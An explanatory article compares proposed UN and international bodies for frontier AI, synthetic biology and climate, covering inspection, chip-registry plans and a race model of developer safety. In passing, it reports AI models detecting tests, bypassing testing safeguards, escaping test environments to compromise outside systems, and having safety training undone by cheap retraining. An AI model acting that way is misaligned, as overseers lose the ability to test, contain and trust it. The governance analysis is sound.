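# Proposed UN agencies for AI, climate change and synthetic biology, and the risk of conflict over emerging technologies

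## UN bodies, the three fields and who covers them now

Politicians, researchers and company heads have proposed new international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), biological technology and climate change, most of them inside or alongside the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states. Some proposals would have one body cover several technologies. AI and biological engineering are often grouped together as emerging technologies, whose abilities are growing faster than the rules for them. Supporters of new bodies argue that a mistake in one country can harm people in every country, and that rivalry over a powerful technology could end in war. Sceptics answer that the UN already has plenty of bodies and that the strongest states tend to ignore the ones they dislike. Existing bodies often do less than their names suggest, and how much new ones would add depends on what the existing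 ones do.

### The three fields

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They learn patterns from huge collections of text, images and computer code, and can then write, program, analyse data or reason about a scientific problem. Increasingly they also work as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training one takes so much computing power that few organizations can afford it. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms built 91% of these models. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. An agreement on frontier AI therefore depends far more on the US and Chinese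 governments and a handful of companies than on the other 191 UN members.

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new or altered biological parts and organisms. Its products range from gene-edited crops to microbes that make chemicals or medicines, as Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) explains. The field is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. In *Synthetic Biology*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board lists weaponization among the risks, along with harm to the environment, food security and public health. A small number of rich countries and companies hold most of the advanced research and patents. But the work does not need a giant data centre, and many more laboratories can do some of it than can train a frontier AI model.

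Climate change results from the greenhouse gases that people release by burning fossil fuels, farming and clearing forests, so it is not a technology like AI or synthetic biology. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set out to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. According to Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, the UN's environment programme has warned that the world is on course for 2.8 °C this century.

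Solar geoengineering, one possible technological response to warming, would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away. The method researchers discuss most uses aircraft to release fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. The particles would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would continue to acidify. Rainfall could shift between regions, and if the flights stopped suddenly, much of the warming they had masked would return within years. A single state with suitable aircraft could begin without the consent of other states, all of which would be affected.

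### The collective-action problem

Six friends eat out and agree to split the bill equally. Steak costs $30 more than pasta but is worth only $15 more to each of them. A diner who orders steak pays only a sixth of the extra cost, $5, and so gains $10. All six reason this way and order steak, so each pays the full $30 extra for something worth $15 to them. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

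A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, because all countries share one climate. Countries could agree to make cuts together, but such an agreement depends on verification, which means checking by inspection or measurement that the parties keep to it. Much of the argument about new agencies is about whether anyone could verify agreements on AI or biology.

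The problem differs by field. Laboratory safety is a weakest-link problem, because an outbreak can start in the least careful laboratory however careful the others are. Money and training for poorly equipped laboratories may therefore do more good than stricter rules for excellent ones. With solar geoengineering, the worry is that one impatient government could do too much and set the temperature for everybody, so states need a rule about who may use it and who may block it.

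### What "a UN agency" can mean

Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions to states are only recommendations. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. Other UN bodies' power to bind a state nearly always comes from a treaty that the state has chosen to join.

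A specialized agency is an organization with its own treaty and members, linked to the UN by agreement. Examples include the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). According to the UN's overview of its system, the agencies are funded by both voluntary contributions and assessed contributions, which are dues that members owe under a formula. Most agencies give each member one vote, while the IMF weights votes by financial stake. Some can bind their members. The World Health Assembly, WHO's assembly of members, can adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including the international spread of disease, and these bind every member that does not opt out in time.

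The General Assembly can create a subsidiary organ by resolution, without a new treaty. Such an organ is therefore quick to set up, but it can at most make recommendations to states, because the Assembly itself can do no more. The Assembly decides who sits on it and who votes. The regular UN budget, which all members fund through assessed dues, normally pays for it, but not always in full. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created its AI panel, asked the Secretary-General to provide staff from existing resources and encouraged governments, foundations and the private sector to donate. AI companies may therefore help fund the panel that assesses their products, although the resolution requires such donations to be public.

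Programmes are also legally subsidiary organs, but they have their own leadership, budget and area of work. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), founded in 1972, relies mainly on voluntary contributions, so a large donor can shrink it by giving less. All UN members have a seat and a vote in its assembly. UNEP cannot impose obligations on them, but it can bring them together to negotiate binding treaties.

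A treaty secretariat is smaller still in legal terms. It is a staff that serves the states that have joined a treaty, known as the parties. The parties fund the secretariat and make the decisions, and any obligations that bind them are in the treaty text. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, in Bonn, works this way.

The last group is the autonomous related organizations, which include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The UN Global Marketplace's *The UN System Organizations* explains that their cooperation agreements with the UN are much like those of specialized agencies, but without the link to Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. In practice, they differ in whom they report to. The IAEA reports to both the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to the notes on a chart of the UN system from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Its members pay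 assessed dues and make voluntary contributions. Each has one vote in the yearly conference, but a board of 35 states makes many of the important decisions. The IAEA can inspect a state's nuclear sites because that state has signed an agreement allowing it.

Politicians use "agency" for all of these bodies, so a call for "a UN agency for AI" may mean anything from a yearly conference to an inspectorate. Knowing which is meant helps in judging whether it could work.

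### Who covers each field in late 2026

| Field | Body | Mandate | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992), with the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement | Negotiate and review action on emissions, adaptation and finance | Treaty duties bind parties; under Paris each state sets its own emissions target; parties decide by consensus |
| Climate | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (1988) | Assess published climate research | Reports only |
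| Climate | UNEP (1972) | Promote environmental protection; publish assessments; host negotiations | Cannot bind states |
| Biology | Biological Weapons Convention (in force since 1975) | Ban the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | Binds parties; has no inspectors; a party may complain to the Security Council |
| Biology | Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Protect living nature, including from risks of synthetic biology | Treaty binds parties, but most decisions only urge or invite; the United States is not a party |
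| Biology | WHO (1948) | Direct and coordinate international health work | Can adopt binding health regulations; has no general right to inspect laboratories |
| AI | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2025) | Assess research on civilian AI in a yearly report and shorter briefs | Reports only; may not prescribe policy |
| AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | Bring governments and others together for up to two days a year | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary |

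Climate has the oldest and fullest set of institutions, but they can stall, as they did in 2026. The parties to the climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so their yearly conference decides by consensus. At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, talks ran almost 50 hours over time and produced no overarching agreement, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a text that did not mention fossil fuels, while Russia and 22 Arab states led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit reference to phasing them out. Vasilopoulos counts it as the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009, and notes that the United States stayed away for the second year running.

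The same conference still adopted 46 narrower decisions, including one that moves an adaptation fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. When decisions require consensus, a determined minority can block agreement on overall political direction, but officials can still settle matters that the minority accepts. The same would probably be true of a new agency that decided by consensus.

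Three bodies cover biology, one each for weapons, nature and health. The Convention on Biological Diversity has done the most sustained work on synthetic biology itself. Its parties set up an expert group in 2014 to consider whether the field needed special rules, and another in 2019 to study risks, including those of gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow). The parties could not agree on how strictly to control gene drives. In 2024 they asked for an action plan and a further expert group. In the usual language of such texts, the decision "urges" parties and "invites" other governments.

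Two years later, states were arguing over wording of about the same strength. The Convention on Biological Diversity's science advisers sent the parties' 2026 conference a draft decision with square brackets, which mark disputed words, around "Adopts", "Takes note of" and "voluntary". States had not agreed whether to adopt the action plan or only note it, or whether to call it voluntary. The plan covers training, access to technology and knowledge sharing, which poorer countries want, but these are not the same as safety. The conference, held in Yerevan in October, adopted a decision on synthetic biology, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*.

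The AI bodies, a panel and a Global Dialogue, are the youngest and the weakest. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country. It published its preliminary report in July 2026, days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva. That meeting drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The attendance matters because the United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. But the meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, which commits nobody. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments. The Assembly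 may then reconsider the terms of both bodies at its session beginning in September 2027.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is another global scientific review of AI, separate from the UN panel. It summarizes the evidence on general-purpose AI and is part of a series that began with a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley in Britain. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries) nominated the report's advisers. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel.

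### What no body does

States have set up places to study and discuss all three fields. Checking and deciding are where the gaps lie.

No international body has the right to access frontier models for testing. According to the United Nations panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they hold a model back, with no standard method and no outside verification. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is routine. Some models can apparently recognize when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust and strengthens the panel's case for independent assessment. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, but neither can oblige a company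 to report one.

Military AI falls outside the mandate of both new UN bodies. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, under a treaty on conventional arms, and no body covers military uses of AI as a whole. This gap is a problem if the main fear is war. The panel also considers malicious military use of biological technology outside its remit. It reports that AI is lowering the expertise private groups need to misuse this technology, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

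Synthetic biology has no standing scientific panel like the one on climate, only expert groups that the biodiversity convention convenes for particular tasks. No one inspects laboratories to check that states are complying with the ban on biological weapons. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has suggested a systematic international risk assessment and including synthetic biology in AI governance.

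No body is responsible for approving, refusing or ordering a halt to a deployment of solar geoengineering. A 1977 treaty forbids hostile manipulation of the environment, but a state could claim that the treaty did not apply because it was only cooling the planet. The closest thing to a rule is a 2010 decision under the biodiversity convention, reprinted in *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (Roguski, 2026), a blog post hostile to the UN. The decision invites governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity goes ahead until there is an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks, except for small, controlled experiments, but governments that decline face no penalty.

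## The agencies that have been proposed

In mid-2023 several academics, companies and governments, along with the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for an "IAEA for AI", a new agency that would oversee powerful models somewhat as the IAEA oversees nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), notes that nobody then had a substantive plan and that critics quickly attacked the idea. Researchers, UN advisers and heads of government have since worked out parts of the design. Some want little more than a small UN office, while Belfield wants inspectors in data centres and a treaty that denies advanced chips to states that refuse inspection.

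### Dividing up the work

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) first identified the tasks, then asked what kind of body could do each. Several of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies such a body would have to oversee.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" lists eight tasks and sorts them into four possible institutions, which could be new or grow out of existing ones. Four of the tasks concern research and its benefits: studying how to make AI safe, building expert agreement on its opportunities and risks, developing frontier models, and giving more countries access to them. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data.

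A Commission on Frontier AI would assess AI research as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that safety work requires. Neither would tell governments or companies what to do. Governments may try to distort the commission's findings, and in 2023 there was little research on advanced AI for it to assess. Companies may refuse to give the safety project access to their models, and the project could draw researchers away from companies, where they might be more useful.

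An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor their compliance. Its precedents include the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring AI to countries that cannot afford to build it, much as Gavi, a partnership of public and private donors, does with vaccines. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that states might accept the standards more readily if they got access to advanced AI in return. But a model useful enough to serve as a reward may also be useful for causing harm.

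Dividing the work this way lets governments start with whatever they can agree on. The UN panel of 2025 has much the same job as the proposed commission, and its co-chair, Bengio, helped write the paper. Nobody has set up the governance organization, which would require governments to accept outside scrutiny. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring between rival powers to be very hard, although they think those powers may share an interest in safety.

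### Inspectors and chips

Like the IAEA, Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety and security standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and access. The IAEA's founding statute directs it both to spread nuclear technology and to guard against its misuse. The promise of access would give states with no frontier AI companies a reason to join the AI agency.

National governments, rather than the agency, would regulate companies directly. Each government would require its own companies to give notice before any training run above a set amount of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). Belfield suggests a threshold of about 10^26 calculations. The threshold is based on compute because governments can measure it before training starts, while a model's dangerous abilities may be discovered only afterwards. Companies would also have to assess the risks,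 protect the model from theft, report how they use their largest data centres and share the results of safety tests. Eventually, they might need government approval before starting a training run and again before releasing the model. The agency would align these national rules and check that members enforced them, so that no government could attract companies by being lax.

The agency would begin its checks by comparing what companies publish with what independent testers find. It would then use remote monitoring, and finally visit data centres. In one remote method that Belfield cites, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor does not learn what the chip is computing.

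Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. He would build on existing cooperation between government AI safety institutes, which test models, and on the international AI summits. He points out that the IAEA's first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

An inspectorate also needs a way to respond when a state refuses inspection. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection in exchange for promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under the chips agreement, only states that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, auditors would track it from owner to owner, and later chips might have built-in monitoring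 features.

Critics of the 2023 calls objected that AI is intangible software, unlike nuclear material. Belfield replies that the finished model may be intangible, but training one takes an enormous, expensive data centre that is hard to hide. He thinks regulators need to watch only 5 to 10 companies. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three suppliers, while each product that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

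This is a good answer for training, but it does not cover what happens afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for anyone to download. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that people can run smaller models of this kind on ordinary computers, where inspectors cannot see them. He also cites research in which retraining a model on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 US cents, undid its safety training. The same can happen to closed models if the developer lets customers retrain them.

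The cost of training a model to a given level of performance also falls, by about tenfold every two years according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. On that trend, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, which many more organizations could afford. Belfield intends the compute threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the largest projects. The agency might therefore stop monitoring models of a given ability just as less careful developers became able to train them.

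Control over chips also has weaknesses. According to Gomes, US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under export restrictions, released a model in January 2025 that it claimed could rival the leading closed ones. The threat of losing chips would also have the least force against the two states that matter most: the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, and China, which has lived with US export controls since 2022. The national rules on which Belfield hoped to build are also less firm than they looked in 2024, since President Trump revoked one of them, a US executive order, in January 2025.

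Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, still wants an international body with a role like the IAEA's. He would rely on chips that can prove what they are running, so that poorer countries could keep using open models under some supervision. He accepts that older chips and the need to protect civil liberties would complicate this.

### Who would belong and who would pay

Belfield's agency would start with countries that already cooperate on testing, most of them US allies, and attract others by offering chips. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the UN's university, sets out the parts of a more traditional UN agency. All member states would sit in an assembly, which would meet every one to three years and elect a governing council. ICAO, one of the paper's model agencies, has a council of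 36 members. A technical commission would do the detailed work. Companies and civil society groups could contribute to meetings but not vote, because governments, unlike companies, answer to citizens.

A binding convention would set general principles, and the members would add more specific standards that they could revise as the technology changed. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues raise the possibility of giving up consensus so that members can revise the standards quickly enough. They also want new scientific assessments at least about once a year, since the IPCC's cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow for AI.

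Universal membership would give an agency a better claim to act for everyone. It is also achievable, or nearly so, since 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. But most states have no frontier AI company to regulate, and they could outvote the few that do. Those few might then stay out. A smaller group that controlled the chips could put pressure on companies immediately, but other states would suspect it of protecting its own lead. Belfield's wider plan would do little to ease that suspicion, because it also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private project, and it leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase.

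Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive arrangement in 2023. Their International AI Organisation would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a government regulates its AI developers properly and leave the inspection of data centres to that government, so states would not have to admit foreign inspectors to their most sensitive facilities. However, a certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator behind it, and a government that wanted its companies to beat foreign competitors would have a motive to overlook violations.

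France's national AI commission recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It also recommended a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Belfield, who reports these plans, expects a single frontier training run to cost billions of dollars before long. At that price, the fund could pay for skills, data and the use of existing models, but it could not keep a public competitor at the frontier.

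### What the UN's advisers recommended

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) makes seven recommendations, none of which is to create an agency. The body's 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, and the report represents the majority's view.

The members recommended a scientific panel that would publish a yearly report, quarterly digests and extra reports when new risks appeared. They wanted governments to meet twice a year to compare policies and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions, because technical bodies had been writing standards for "fairness" and "safety" without agreeing on what the words meant. The members also proposed common principles for the data used to train AI. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, partly staffed by people on loan from other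 UN bodies, would support these efforts.

The two remaining recommendations were for poorer countries. A network of training centres would offer expertise, data and computing time to researchers and officials, and a global fund would help support it with money and donated resources from governments and companies. According to the UN AI Advisory Body, none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. Its members hoped to "put a floor under the AI divide", but thought it unrealistic to promise such countries the computing power that even rich ones struggle to get.

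The members considered an international agency but wrote that they were "not recommending this action currently". They said that large international institutions are hard to build in practice, and they preferred a light network that could work through existing ones. They added that AI might one day require a body with more authority, able to monitor, verify, enforce and respond to emergencies, and that they might reconsider if the risks became more acute.

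There is a reasonable case for this caution, since a panel or a forum needs no new treaty and any later agency would need the scientific knowledge that a panel collects. But none of the seven recommendations would give inspectors access to a company that refused them. Governments then took up the panel and a reduced form of the policy meeting, the Global Dialogue, which meets once a year instead of twice as the advisers had asked.

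### The calls of autumn 2026

Two years after the advisers decided against an agency, a group of political leaders asked the UN to reconsider one. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Its 22 original signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa.

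The signatories write that AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. They want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments would share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

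These powers are weaker than those of Belfield's agency. Suppose a company trains a model whose ability to break into well-defended computer networks exceeds an agreed threshold. The institution would first have to learn of this from the company, its government or the institution's own tests. It could then call a meeting, but it would have no power to halt anything. Unless its own government stopped it, the company could release the model while the diplomats were still travelling. A duty to meet could still be useful, since it would give rival governments a fixed occasion to exchange information before they assumed the worst about each other.

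Hindustan Times also points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch, and Quadratín's *Plantean ante la ONU crear organismo internacional para supervisar la IA* (2026) adds that India, Japan and South Korea were not either. Since the United States and China dominate frontier AI, an institution with only the signatories as members would have very little development to verify.

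OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, Gizmodo reported. The companies' support would make inspection easier, but each has an interest in rules that bind its competitors as well.

In an October letter, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a body with a much narrower job. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, it would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which it would eventually make public. The scientists also proposed that developers at first keep frontier models air-gapped, or physically disconnected from outside networks. The letter followed incidents in which models escaped poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems.

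Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about any threat to human existence. His argument is a reason to doubt the more ambitious agencies, but it hardly counts against the scientists' body. Aviation authorities collect accident reports and set technical standards because engineering fails. Governments could agree to do the same for AI without first settling how dangerous it may become, which makes this body one of the easier ones to negotiate. The registry is its weak point, because companies have good reason to keep embarrassing incidents quiet unless a law requires them to report.

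Other initiatives are still at an early stage. In November, Guterres asked governments to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

### The same tasks in biology and climate

A new agency for biology or climate would have to work alongside treaties and organizations that already do some of this work. In biology the largest gap is in verifying compliance, but Belfield's case for inspecting data centres does not apply well to synthetic biology. His case depends on frontier AI needing a few huge sites, whereas synthetic biology is done in so many laboratories that inspectors could visit only a fraction of them. Inspectors would also struggle to tell hostile work from peaceful work, since both may use the same equipment.

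Scientific assessment would be easier to add. The UN's science advisers have suggested a risk assessment for synthetic biology, which would resemble the work of the AI commission that Ho and colleagues described. A standing panel could do it without entering laboratories.

Climate change already has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the designers of AI bodies want to copy. Governments also have a fairly good idea of how much coal, oil and gas each country burns, so checking emissions is easier than agreeing to cut them. A climate agency would add most if its members could make decisions when they can't reach consensus, but governments have been least willing to grant that power. For solar geoengineering, even a modest right to call states together could help. It would be clearer when to use that right, because aircraft releasing particles into the upper atmosphere would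 be more obvious than a dangerous ability hidden in an AI model.

All three fields need ways to assess the science, agree on rules, check whether states follow them and help poorer countries take part. Control over inputs is much more prominent in the AI proposals because so few companies make the chips that AI needs.

| Function | Proposed for AI | Biology in late 2026 | Climate in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
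| Assess the science | Commission (Ho and colleagues); panel (UN AI Advisory Body), which the UN created in 2025 | Temporary expert groups; UN science advisers suggest a systematic risk assessment | IPCC |
| Set rules | Common safety standards (Ho and colleagues; Belfield); containment standards (the scientists' letter) | Ban on biological weapons; WHO health regulations; mostly voluntary decisions on synthetic biology | Each state sets its own emissions target |
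| Check compliance | Remote monitoring and inspection (Belfield); "enable verification" (the September call) | No inspectors for the weapons ban | Review of what states report |
| Control inputs | Chip registry and import ban (Belfield); chips that prove what they run (Gomes) | Treaty ban on helping anyone to make biological weapons | No treaty limit on producing fossil fuels |
| Share benefits and costs | Collaborative (Ho and colleagues); global fund and training network (UN AI Advisory Body) | Plan for training and access to technology | Climate funds, including one for adaptation |
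| Respond to incidents | Meeting of states at a threshold (the September call); incident registry (the scientists' letter) | WHO can declare a health emergency; states can complain to the Security Council about weapons | No body responsible for halting solar geoengineering |

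## How a race between developers lowers safety

An agency's rules have to work against its members' existing incentives, which differ between the three fields. Emissions are a joint-effort problem, in which the result depends on everyone's total contribution. Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 3 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. No country gains by cutting alone. If all ten cut, each receives 10 at a cost of 3. If only seven cut, each of them still comes out ahead by 4, while the other three receive 7 without cutting. The temptation to leave makes such an agreement fragile, but it can deliver most of its benefits without full membership.

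Laboratory safety can be modeled as a weakest-link problem. Suppose each of ten laboratories can pay 3 for precautions, and each gains 10 if nothing escapes from any of them. Nine careful laboratories gain nothing if the tenth has a leak. But a laboratory that trusts the other nine to take precautions has no reason to skip its own, because it would lose 10 to save 3. The other nine could also pay for the tenth's precautions, which would cost them only a third of a unit each. In reality, nine careful laboratories do make an outbreak less likely, even if the tenth is careless.

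Frontier AI development is largely a contest to get there first. A careful developer that takes time for precautions may lose its lead to a careless one. A partial agreement on AI could therefore backfire, although a partial agreement on emissions would still help. The fields overlap, since makers of solar panels also compete for a lead, and AI has a weakest-link problem once anyone can download a powerful model. Still, the contest is the problem that AI developers themselves complain about.

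### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winning team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

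A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − d, so overtaking is worth at most that much to it. If the rival holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s and the rival gets 1 − e when it does, so holding back is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore holds back as long as

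s − d ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ d/e.

The leader would suffer from a disaster too, so it wants as much safety as possible without losing the race. It chooses a safety level of s = d/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is s = 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the rival could win with safety just below 0.4. Winning would be worth just under 0.4 to the rival, compared with 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for holding back, so it would overtake, and the winner would be less safe than before. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's highest sustainable safety level falls to about 0.17. Halving enmity to 0.3 would then raise it to about 0.33, as would doubling the lead.

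Neither team is reckless or wants a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach this point gradually, as each reduces its precautions a little in response to the other.

### More teams and more information

To see what happens on average, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. When nobody knows anything, for example, all n teams choose s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is greater than 1. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

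| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.6 | 5 teams, e = 0.6 | 2 teams, e = 0.3 | 5 teams, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 58% | 75% | 49% | 62% |
| Everyone's | 48% | 72% | 27% | 51% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row, mainly because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. The one exception in the model is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

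More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. In the table, teams knowing only their own capability is more dangerous than teams knowing everyone's, but at maximum enmity and a higher µ it is safer.

### What an agency could change

An agency could reduce how much developers give up to be safe. In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the leader could choose twice as much safety for the same loss, and the team with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6 could raise its safety from 0.5 to the maximum. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed might have this effect if it developed methods that companies could adopt cheaply.

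It could also reduce the number of competing teams by encouraging them to merge or work on a joint project. This would concentrate power over the technology, which many people fear as much as an accident.

Enmity may be easier to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. A promise to share the benefits could also help, because the losers of the race would then be better off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study one such promise, in which companies commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits from AI.

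The model has no regulator, but in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding one. Suppose an agency requires both teams to keep their safety level, s, at 0.8 or above, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses 0.9, a rival that obeys the rule can't overtake it. At an enmity of 0.6, the rule therefore raises the winner's safety from about 0.17 to 0.9, far more than any plausible reduction in enmity would.

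But a rival that secretly went just below 0.8 would win, which would be worth almost 0.8 to it, while obeying is worth only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A leader that suspected cheating would have to cut its own precautions in self-defence. A common standard is therefore the most powerful of these measures and depends most on verification.

### Testing the assumptions

Nobody has measured enmity between companies, or one company's lead over another, on the model's scale, so its percentages are not forecasts. The direction of its results is more useful, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold for frontier AI.

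The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that an AI system may need some safety to work in the real world at all. Companies want products that follow instructions, and they would pay for this kind of safety even without a UN agency. The objection is weaker for rare disasters, because an AI system can sell well for years before one happens.

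The model also assumes that the teams share the harm from a disaster equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds and assumes the opposite, that only the developer that ignores safety bears the risk. This may fit a faulty product that ruins its maker's reputation. Losing control of a very capable system would be closer to the shared disaster, and people most often propose an international agency for that case.

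Real developers may not calculate as the model assumes either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studied people and AI language models playing a simplified race. A safe move advanced a company by 1, while an unsafe move advanced it by 1.5 but raised its risk of losing everything. The language models tended towards extreme strategies, while the people varied more. Some companies may therefore be more careful than the model predicts, but one careless company near the front can still put pressure on all the others.

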